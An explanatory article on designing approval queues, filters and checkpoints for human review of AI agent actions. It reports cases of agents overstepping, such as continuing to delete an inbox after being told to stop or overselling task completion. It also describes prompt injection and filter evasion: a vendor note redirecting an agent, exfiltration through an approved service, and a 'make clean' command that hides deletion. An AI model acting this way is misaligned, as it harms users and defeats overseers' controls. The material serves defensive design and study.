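# Designing queues, batches and approval screens for human review of AI agent actions

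## What a reviewer of agent actions does and how misses are measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. Many agent products pause before some of these actions and ask a person to decide. The paused action is an approval request, the person who allows or denies it is the reviewer, and the requests still waiting form a queue. The purpose is to catch harmful or mistaken actions before they happen. How many the reviewer catches depends partly on skill and partly on design: which actions need approval, the order and groups in which they arrive, and what else is on the screen. Researchers have only recently begun controlled studies of agent approval, so much of the useful evidence comes from older kinds of review, such as radiologists reading scans.

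### One request, from proposal to execution

OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support agent with a tool for cancelling orders, which the developer has marked as needing approval. A user writes "Cancel order 123," and the model responds with a call to the tool for order 123. The software around the model records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the pending call with a saved state of the run. The developer's application can then show the call to someone, who approves or rejects it. The application resumes the run from the saved state, and the tool cancels the order if the call was approved.

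The application can store the state, so the reviewer can answer in two seconds or the next morning, which makes a queue possible. The guide's sample code approves every pending call in a loop without asking anyone. That is fine for a demonstration, but it shows that pausing a call does not ensure that anyone reviews it.

The pause holds because ordinary software enforces it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. A model may or may not follow such an instruction. Yan's system therefore puts a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program receives every call and forwards it, blocks it or prompts the user. According to Anthropic, the application,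 not the model, likewise enforces the permission rules in Claude Code, a coding agent.

An approval prompt can show the reviewer little information. A Claude Code prompt for a terminal command shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a few options. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule, which for a terminal command applies in later sessions in the same code repository, so one click may approve many later requests that no reviewer sees. "No" with a typed comment sends the comment to the model as the reason, and the agent continues. "No" without a comment usually stops the agent.

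An action can also change between approval and execution. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that an approval should cover only the exact tool, file and recipient the reviewer saw, and that the action should be checked again if any of them changes.

### Actions, plans, results and logs

In commercial products, users usually approve actions one at a time. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, walked through five commercial agents and found that four relied on frequent prompts to the user at least some of the time. A person can also review the agent's plan before work starts, the finished result, or the log of its actions. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for agents that use a web browser, offers all of these.

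Reviewing a plan, approving an action and checking the finished result catch different mistakes. Somebody buying museum tickets can correct the plan so that the agent uses the museum's own website, but can't tell from the plan that the agent will pick the wrong day. They might notice when asked to approve the payment, if the date is on the screen. Checking the finished result is often not the safest option. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave Magentic-UI to twelve employees of a large technology firm. One of them added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, read in the log that all three items were in the cart, and believed it, although the cart held only two. On a harder task, working out the saving from annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

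Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic reads the low figure as a sign that many users click through out of habit. That may well be right, but the percentages can't establish it, because most single actions are harmless and a careful reviewer would also allow nearly all of them. People also reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. To judge reviewers by their rejection rate, someone has to know which items should have been rejected.

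A log comes too late to stop the action it records, but it may help someone undo that action or change the agent before the next one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for drift over many cases and eventually retraining the system. Logs allow review at a large scale. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran an automated monitor over tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts and went to human teams, and many of these came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared both whether they could undo an action and whether they could work out afterwards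 what had happened.

### Counting catches, misses and false denials

Reviewers' misses can't be counted until someone decides which requests were harmful, and that may not be clear from the request alone. Yan counts an action as overreach when it falls outside what the user asked for, so the same deletion can be necessary in one task and overreach in another. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, and the next approval request is to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the user has approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so the request is harmful only because of the file's history.

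With the right answers in hand, every decision falls into one of four groups. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes, introduces them through a radiologist looking for a tumour on a CT scan, who can find it, miss it, report one that is not there, or correctly report nothing. A reviewer of agent actions can likewise deny a harmful request (a catch), allow it (a miss), deny a harmless one (a false denial) or correctly allow it. Two rates summarise the results:

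- **Catch rate** = harmful requests denied ÷ all harmful requests
- **False denial rate** = harmless requests denied ÷ all harmless requests

Neither measure is much use alone, since a reviewer who denies everything has a perfect catch rate. The other number needed is prevalence, the share of all requests that are harmful.

Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 actions a day for review and 20 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 0.2%. If the reviewers have a catch rate of 70% and a false denial rate of 5%, they stop 14 harmful actions and miss 6. They also deny 499 of the 9,980 harmless actions, so only 14 of their 513 denials, under 3%, are correct. Their overall accuracy is about 95%, but accuracy is a poor measure of their performance because someone who approved every request unread would score 99.8%.

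The 0.2% is an assumption. Real rates depend on what counts as harm and on which actions reach a person. As a rough comparison, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* puts severe overselling of success, such as declaring an incomplete task done, at 1.8% of coding sessions. A session usually contains many actions, so the rate per action is probably much lower.

### Separating skill from caution

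Reviewers can raise their catch rate by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or simply by denying more requests. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose it for people who check AI output in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and it applies to approvals with little adjustment.

The theory treats each request as producing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful requests produce more on average, but the amounts vary, so a graph of suspicion has two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless requests and one for harmful ones. The reviewer denies whatever lies above a certain point, the decision threshold. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*,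 give the formulas, which in the vocabulary of approvals are:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false denial rate)

c = −½[z(catch rate) + z(false denial rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. The curve is centred at zero, and distances along it are measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the centre. z(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the curve to its left, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.524, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. Spreadsheets have z built in (NORMSINV in Excel).

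The first formula follows from the picture. If reviewers deny 5% of harmless requests, their threshold must sit 1.645 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. If they catch 70% of harmful requests, the centre of the harmful curve must lie another 0.524 standard deviations above the threshold. The distance between the centres is the sum of the two, about 2.17. The threshold's distance from the midpoint between the centres is c, which here is 0.56. A positive c means that the reviewers lean towards allowing requests, and a negative c means that they lean towards denying them.

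Suppose the company tells its reviewers to be stricter, but they become no better at judging requests, so d′ stays at 2.17. To catch 90% of harmful actions, they must lower the threshold until z(false denial rate) equals 1.282 − 2.169, or −0.887, which gives a false denial rate of about 18.7%. Each day they catch four more harmful actions but make nearly 1,400 more false denials. The table compares this with a reviewer who reaches the same catch rate through better judgment.

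| | d′ | c | Harmful actions caught (of 20) | Harmless actions denied (of 9,980) | Share of denials that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.17 | 0.56 | 14 | 499 | 2.7% |
| Lower threshold, same judgment | 2.17 | −0.20 | 18 | about 1,870 | 1.0% |
| Better judgment, same false denial rate | 2.93 | 0.18 | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |

Even the better reviewer is wrong in more than 96% of denials, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1. For half the denials to be right at a 90% catch rate, d′ would have to be about 4.2. People also miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so holding the 70% constant, if anything, overstates how many harmful actions reviewers catch.

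Both quantities changed together in an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which 80 volunteers judged requests on one of four approval screens. With a conventional prompt, participants caught 54 of 120 harmful requests and denied 10 of 120 harmless ones. With a screen that restated the user's instruction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps, they caught 91 and wrongly denied 17. The fuller screen made participants better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (d′ rose from about 1.26 to 1.77) and more willing to deny requests (c fell from about 0.75 to 0.19). Most denials were correct because half of the requests in the experiment were harmful. At the fuller screen's rates, a queue of 10,000 actions with 20 harmful ones would produce about 15 catches and 1,400 false denials.

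Mistaking one quantity for the other can lead to the wrong remedy. As Stanislaw and Todorov recount, radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, until researchers found that this was partly because their thresholds differed. Radiologists were then told to go through all images with a low threshold first and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. Factory inspectors often find fewer faults as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold has moved. The remedies based on that finding would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones.

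The formulas assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Testing this requires reviewers to rate their suspicion on a scale, because allow-or-deny decisions alone don't provide enough information. Pooling different people's decisions, as in the calculation from the approval experiment, is safe only when those people have similar thresholds and skill. Also, z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, rates that small samples can easily produce. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of denials and 1 to the number of requests, for both harmful and harmless requests. A reviewer who caught 20 out of 20 harmful requests then has a catch rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

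### How far radiology, moderation and code review carry over

Radiologists reading screening scans, content moderators checking posts and programmers reviewing a colleague's code can make the same two errors as someone approving agent actions. Radiologists and moderators are trained reviewers who do the work for a living, in long sessions. A code reviewer is usually a colleague taking a break from other programming, and the person approving an agent's actions is often whoever set the task and is now busy with something else. Radiology is the closest match in how rarely there is something to catch. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of true targets in cancer screening well below 1%. Moderation queues tend to hold many more real violations, because user reports and classifiers fill them, and code reviewers commonly find something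 to correct. All these reviewers get patchy feedback. A missed tumour may show up on a later scan, an appeal may expose a wrongful removal, and a bug may surface in use, but a person who lets an agent send out the wrong file may never hear of it. Moderators can restore a post and programmers can revert a change, but radiologists cannot undo a delay in diagnosing cancer. Agent actions range from a file edit that takes a second to reverse to a payment that nobody can recall. In a study by Anthropic that Cosmic summarises, only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible, so most wrong approvals may be easy to repair and a small number may do serious harm.

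Radiology is therefore the better guide to how reviewers perform when the problems they look for are rare, and code review to how people check work when checking interrupts their main job. Someone approving agent actions often faces both conditions and gets less feedback than a radiologist or code reviewer.

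## Deciding which actions a person must review

At 40 seconds each, reviewing the 10,000 daily actions in the running example would take 111 hours, a full day's work for fourteen people. Few companies would pay for that, so most actions have to run without anyone's approval, and a designer has to decide which ones.

A person can approve single actions, plans or finished results, or check the work at chosen checkpoints. An automated filter can also decide which actions need a person. Products often offer several of these options. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the manual for Claude Code, describes a manual mode that asks before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network access. In plan mode, the agent explores the code before changing it. In auto mode, which is now the built-in default for terminal sessions, a second model reviews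 actions instead of the user. Another mode bypasses nearly all checks.

### Asking about every action

Requiring approval for every action ensures that a person sees each harmful one, but people usually approved the harmful actions in the study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran either way. The testers denied the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The filter alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped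 6, and subtraction gives the rest:

| | Tester denied | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Filter allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the filter could block a command, together they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the filter alone. The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the filter missed 11.0%. If their misses were unrelated, about 100 commands (9.5%) would have got past both, but 110 did. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the filter blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Apparently the commands that got past the filter were also harder for people to spot, which is a problem for anyone relying on a person to catch what the filter misses.

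The figure of 943 also assumes that a block by either the filter or a tester is final. In many products, the filter only flags an action and a person then decides. If the testers had reviewed the 937 flagged commands and approved them at the same rate as in the study, they would have stopped only 137. People would probably look more carefully at a rare prompt that carries a warning, but the study did not test that.

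The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for reviewers in general. Anthropic sells Claude Code and had an interest in the result. The testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. The announcement also gives no false denial rate for the testers, so we can't tell how much of the problem was poor judgment and how much was readiness to approve. If they denied 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code users do with prompts in ordinary use, their d′ was about 0.8. If they denied 10%, it was below 0.2, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

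Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm from 0 to 10. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that scored 7 or more, the level of deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions may have included riskier work.

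### Why people stop reading prompts

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the filter's catch rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with habituation. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

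Habituation was a problem long before AI agents. Web browsers have long warned people about sites with faulty security certificates, and most of those sites were harmless ones whose owners had let a certificate expire or set it up badly. People who clicked through nearly always reached the page they wanted safely, so they learned to click through the next warning. A reviewer in the running example gets the same lesson from seeing 499 harmless actions for every harmful one.

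Phones have used two designs for requesting app permissions. In the first, an app listed everything it wanted at installation, and the user accepted the whole list or did without the app. Smartphone makers have since largely settled on asking when an app needs something, such as the user's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that this suits ordinary apps because they need only a handful of permissions while running. Neither design fits an agent well, because it may need several pieces of personal data for a single request, and often nobody can list them in advance. The phone research also found that people granted too many permissions or too few because they misunderstood the request, were misled by the interface or were tired of deciding. According to Yan's review of earlier work, repeated privacy notices add up to a substantial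 burden, and consent fatigue may make each further prompt less effective.

Users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of single prompts, which fits this history, although, as the previous section explained, rejection rates don't measure whether people are catching harm. The same users push back often when the agent asks rarely and the question is about how the work will be done. The reason for the change over time is less clear. Anthropic put approvals of single prompts at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. Users may have grown more habituated, but the agent may also have been proposing fewer bad actions.

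### Standing rules and bypass modes

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same because an interpreter runs whatever program it is given. The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

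A designer who adds prompts therefore can't assume that users will see them. Prompts about trivial commands may lead a user to write a rule that also allows dangerous ones. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules so that the commands still reach the filter, and it restores the rules when the user leaves.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent mid-task more often. That may be a sensible way to supervise one agent, but it requires someone who is watching and knows enough to notice when the work goes wrong, which is hard to do with several agents at once.

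Standing rules might work better if users thought about them beforehand instead of clicking through them mid-task. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

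Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while those who set rules blocked only 39.6%. Only 15 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead did so under an "allow" rule. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them during the day, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. It is unclear why they approved more than the other group, though they may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is also weaker than a fully randomised one, because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group alone after the first round. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but after counting the time spent writing the rules, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

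A standing permission can also make one mistake permanent. Wu, Yang and colleagues asked about 200 people which data an imagined assistant could share to complete various tasks. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they chose "always share" 30% of the time and chose to share it just once 48% of the time. Someone who mistakenly shares a passport number once may notice the mistake the next time the assistant asks, but an assistant with permission to "always share" won't ask again.

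### Choosing checkpoints by the time they save

An agent can also run several steps and then stop for a person to check them. Most agents that do long browser or desktop tasks leave checking to the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that places checks where they minimise the expected time to a correct result.

They started by watching eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. A person would look at the result and, if it seemed wrong, go back through the steps to find the first error, tell the agent how to correct it, and wait while the agent redid everything from that point. Frequent checks take more time to confirm, but with few checks, an error leaves the person more steps to search through and the agent more work to redo.

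Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is then

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(i, j) × T\*(j) + Σ P(m) × [diagnose(i+1 … m) + correct(m) + redo(m … j) + T\*(m−1)]

P(i, j) is the probability that every step from i+1 to j is correct, which is the product of the steps' accuracies. With 90% accuracy per step, five unchecked steps are all correct 59% of the time. The sum covers each step m from i+1 to j where the first error could occur, and P(m) is the probability that it occurs there. T\*(k) is the expected time from step k to the end when later checks are chosen to minimize it. A program computes T\*(k) for the last steps first and works backwards.

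In a five-step example, Zhou and colleagues set the agent's accuracy at 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% for the successive steps and weighted confirming, inspecting and redoing a step equally. After a check at step 1, the best schedule checks again at steps 2 and 3 and then not until step 5, so the checks are closer together where the agent is less reliable.

In a test of the model, 48 participants supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. With the model's checkpoints, a task took 229 seconds on average, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds it took with a single check at the end. Almost all of the time saved came from tasks with early errors. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

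The experiment measured speed and preference, not whether people catch more harmful actions. Nearly every trial contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert. At the accuracies in the study, an agent would finish only about a third of tasks without a mistake. A more reliable agent, with 99% accuracy on each of twelve steps, would finish 89% of its runs without an error, so checks before the end would save little time on average. The schedule would then include fewer checks, even if one of the steps were a bank transfer, because the model includes only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the model, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions whatever the agent's accuracy. For work that somebody can redo, such as an edited image or a draft, the current model is a reasonable guide.

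### What an automated filter lets through

Claude Code's auto mode uses a filter that reviews only some actions, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Reading and searching files need no review because they change nothing. Edits inside the project folder also skip review because the user can inspect and reverse them later. The filter reviews shell commands, web requests, use of outside services and changes to files elsewhere. In the first stage, a model answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same material in a second stage before deciding. When the filter blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation so it can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

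Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and misses on two sets of dangerous actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed (52 actions) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On the real cases, the second stage improves discriminability (d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6) and raises the decision threshold, so it produces far fewer false alarms but more misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The post concludes that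 auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched off the checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Unclear instructions are therefore a natural test of the filter. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission ambiguous. Yan cites similar research in which automated permission systems missed some of the actions that exceeded the user's permission.

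The text of a command can also hide the harm it will do. The filter receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the contents of the files that the agent reads. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean", which usually deletes temporary build files. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of their examples it deletes the source code and its entire history. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. With auto mode, using an OpenAI model as its classifier, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With no approval, 71.6% did, but that agent ran outside Claude Code, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

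Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, here without network access. Caper records what changed, gives a model a short report of the effects, and either keeps the changes or undoes them. Harm fell to 7.8% of the tasks, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. When the same model had to predict the effects from the command and its files instead of seeing them, harm was lower still, at 3.9%, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. None of the tasks included an attacker who knew about the sandbox and delayed the damage.

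The same experiments show that checking an action's result is sometimes too late to prevent harm. In one system, the agent saw a summary of its changes after each command and could undo them itself. On a separate set of 682 tasks, 21.2% ended in harm under that system, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval at all. This happened because undoing a file change does not reverse the leak of a password already sent off the machine.

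Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, raised a similar worry the day after Anthropic's August announcement. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a program that actually steals data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop that, though a person reading the same command would probably not stop it either.

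### What a filter does to the human queue

Suppose the company in the running example installs a filter that sends its reviewers 1,000 of the 10,000 actions, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones. The filter is about as accurate as the first stage of Anthropic's filter. The reviewers still catch 70% of the harmful actions they see and wrongly deny 5% of the harmless ones.

| | No filter | Filter forwards 1,000 |
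|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the queue | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Review time at 40 seconds each | 111 hours | 11 hours |
| Harmful actions caught | 14 of 20 (70%) | 12.6 of 20 (63%) |
| Harmless actions denied | 499 | 49 |
| Share of denials that are right | 2.7% | 20% |

The filter removes 90% of the work and 90% of the false denials. It also lets two harmful actions run unreviewed, so the overall catch rate falls from 70% to 63%. To get back to 14 catches, the reviewers would have to catch 78% of the harmful actions that reach them. They might manage it, because they have fewer prompts to get used to and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common.

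Yan's experiment gives little support for that hope. In a third group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions itself and forwarded the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. Participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions. However, overreach was common in both groups and the session was short, so rarity and habituation had little chance to affect the results. The results could differ in a queue where only one action in 500 is harmful.

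The company could also let the filter block actions by itself. At the rates Anthropic reports for both stages together, it would stop about 17 of the 20 harmful actions and block about 40 harmless ones. If those rates hold for this company's agents, the filter alone would catch more than the filter and reviewers combined, which catch 12.6. Asking people to decide only where Anthropic's two stages disagree wouldn't help much, because that queue would hold about 810 actions, two of them harmful, which is barely a higher proportion than with no filter. Reviewers are more useful for actions where a miss would do serious harm, whether or not the filter flags them.

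### A sorting rule

Anthropic's 0-to-10 scale for harm suggests how to find those actions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because the user can fully reverse it and it affects nothing outside the local workspace. At 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A workable rule uses the same considerations:

- Run an action without asking if it is easy to undo and stays inside the workspace.
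- Send it to a person, whatever the filter says, if nobody can reliably undo it and it either reaches outside the workspace or could cost more than a set amount.
- Block it without asking if no legitimate task would need it.
- Leave everything else to the filter.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach and cost | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file under version control | Yes, in seconds | Workspace only | Run; check the result |
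| Run a script that came with the project | Depends on the script | Unknown from the command | Sandbox and filter |
| Discard a day's unsaved code changes | No | Workspace, but costly | Person |
| Send a file to a customer | No | Outside | Person |
| Delete rows from a production database | Only from a backup | Shared system, costly | Person |
| Post a password on a public site | No | Outside, very costly | Block |

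A person may need to review only a small share of the actions. Cosmic reported that 0.8% of actions in a study by Anthropic were irreversible. At that rate, the running example produces 80 irreversible actions a day, which take 53 minutes to review.

A rough calculation helps to set the amount. Leaving aside the cost of false denials, a review pays for itself when

prevalence × catch rate × loss from one harmful action > cost of one review

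At $60 an hour, 40 seconds of a reviewer's time costs 67 cents. With a prevalence of 0.2% and a catch rate of 70%, review is worthwhile only for actions that could do more than about $480 of damage. This threshold drops to about $53 at the filtered queue's prevalence of 1.8%. In the unfiltered queue, it rises to about $2,450 if reviewers catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. All three thresholds are too low if each extra prompt makes people read the others less carefully.

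Both reversibility and reach are easy to misjudge. A user can delete a public post, but some people will already have read it. Anthropic describes an attack that shows how reach can be misjudged. Its office-work agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved internet addresses. A malicious file contained instructions for the agent to use the attacker's account to upload the user's documents to Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. To judge reach, a designer has to consider who could get the data as well as which server receives it.

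Limiting what an agent can reach often removes the need to decide whether a person must review an action. When Anthropic put Claude Code's commands in a sandbox that allowed writing only inside the workspace and blocked the network by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic went further with Cowork because most of its users are not programmers and could not be expected to judge whether a shell command was safe. It ran the agent's code in a separate virtual machine that could open only the folders the user had chosen.

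## Adding known test cases so that rare errors are found

In the running example, only 18 of the 1,000 requests that reach reviewers each day are harmful, even with the filter in place, which is few enough for the low-prevalence effect to matter. The company can raise the prevalence further by adding seeded test cases, which are fake requests that a careful reviewer should deny. Many airports do something similar with their baggage screeners. The idea comes from about twenty years of visual search experiments, many of which had students look for letters on a screen, so not all of the findings carry over to reviewing agents' actions.

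### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial X-ray images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that people who rarely find a target need more evidence before they report one, and also stop looking sooner (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). A reviewer of agent actions might notice an odd recipient and let it pass because odd recipients have always turned out to be fine, or might click "approve" before reading as far as the recipient.

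Caruso and colleagues pooled this research in July 2026, using 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications. At low prevalence, the decision threshold was 1.80 standard deviations stricter (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is a very large effect. Discriminability was 0.13 standard deviations lower (−0.11 to 0.37), a difference that chance could easily produce. So when targets are rare, people can generally still tell them from harmless items but need stronger evidence before reporting one. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

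The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%. The filtered queue's 1.8% is close to that range, but the unfiltered queue's 0.2% is far below it.

Feedback after every trial made the threshold shift larger by about one standard deviation, though the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. When targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. A green tick after every harmless approval would probably make reviewers more lenient for the same reason. People who approve agent actions seldom get feedback, so experiments that provide it may overstate how much rarity affects them.

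The effect also appears in real work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. They also raised more false alarms in that session (27% against 20%), although that difference could be chance. By the formulas given earlier, d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, and c went from 0.16 to −0.28. Unlike the pooled experiments, this one suggests that the radiologists were somewhat worse at distinguishing cancers in the clinic, as well as using a stricter threshold there. But a clinic and a test session differ in more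 than prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

The rarity of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from the game Airport Scanner, in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to see. Still, a reviewer who often catches wrong payment amounts may not be more alert to a leaked password.

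### Probe trials

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts, including making people wait before answering, showing them half of the items at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out the areas they had not looked at. An approval screen that greys out its "approve" button for five seconds relies on the same idea as the forced wait.

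Misleading people about their performance changes their behaviour, but not usefully. Kunar and colleagues had 60 volunteers search mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. Volunteers who were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the average, missed fewer than a group that got no feedback. But they also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without (d′) did not change reliably. An honest message worked better in a later experiment, where volunteers missed fewer cancers after the researchers stressed the medical importance of the task.

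*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried in 2007 increased the detection of rare targets. Wolfe's group interrupted a long search at 2% prevalence with ten bursts of 40 trials in which half the images contained a target, and gave feedback only during the bursts. Misses at 2% prevalence fell to the level seen at 50%, but false alarms rose. The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

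Becker and colleagues therefore tried spreading the extra trials out. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling the letter L. Each student did 250 ordinary trials, 10% of them with a T, twice, once with 50 extra trials added and once without. About half the students got the extra trials as a burst in the middle. The rest got probe trials, which were scattered through the session and always contained a T that the screen circled afterward. Both versions raised the share of Ts found in ordinary trials by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took longer to decide that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

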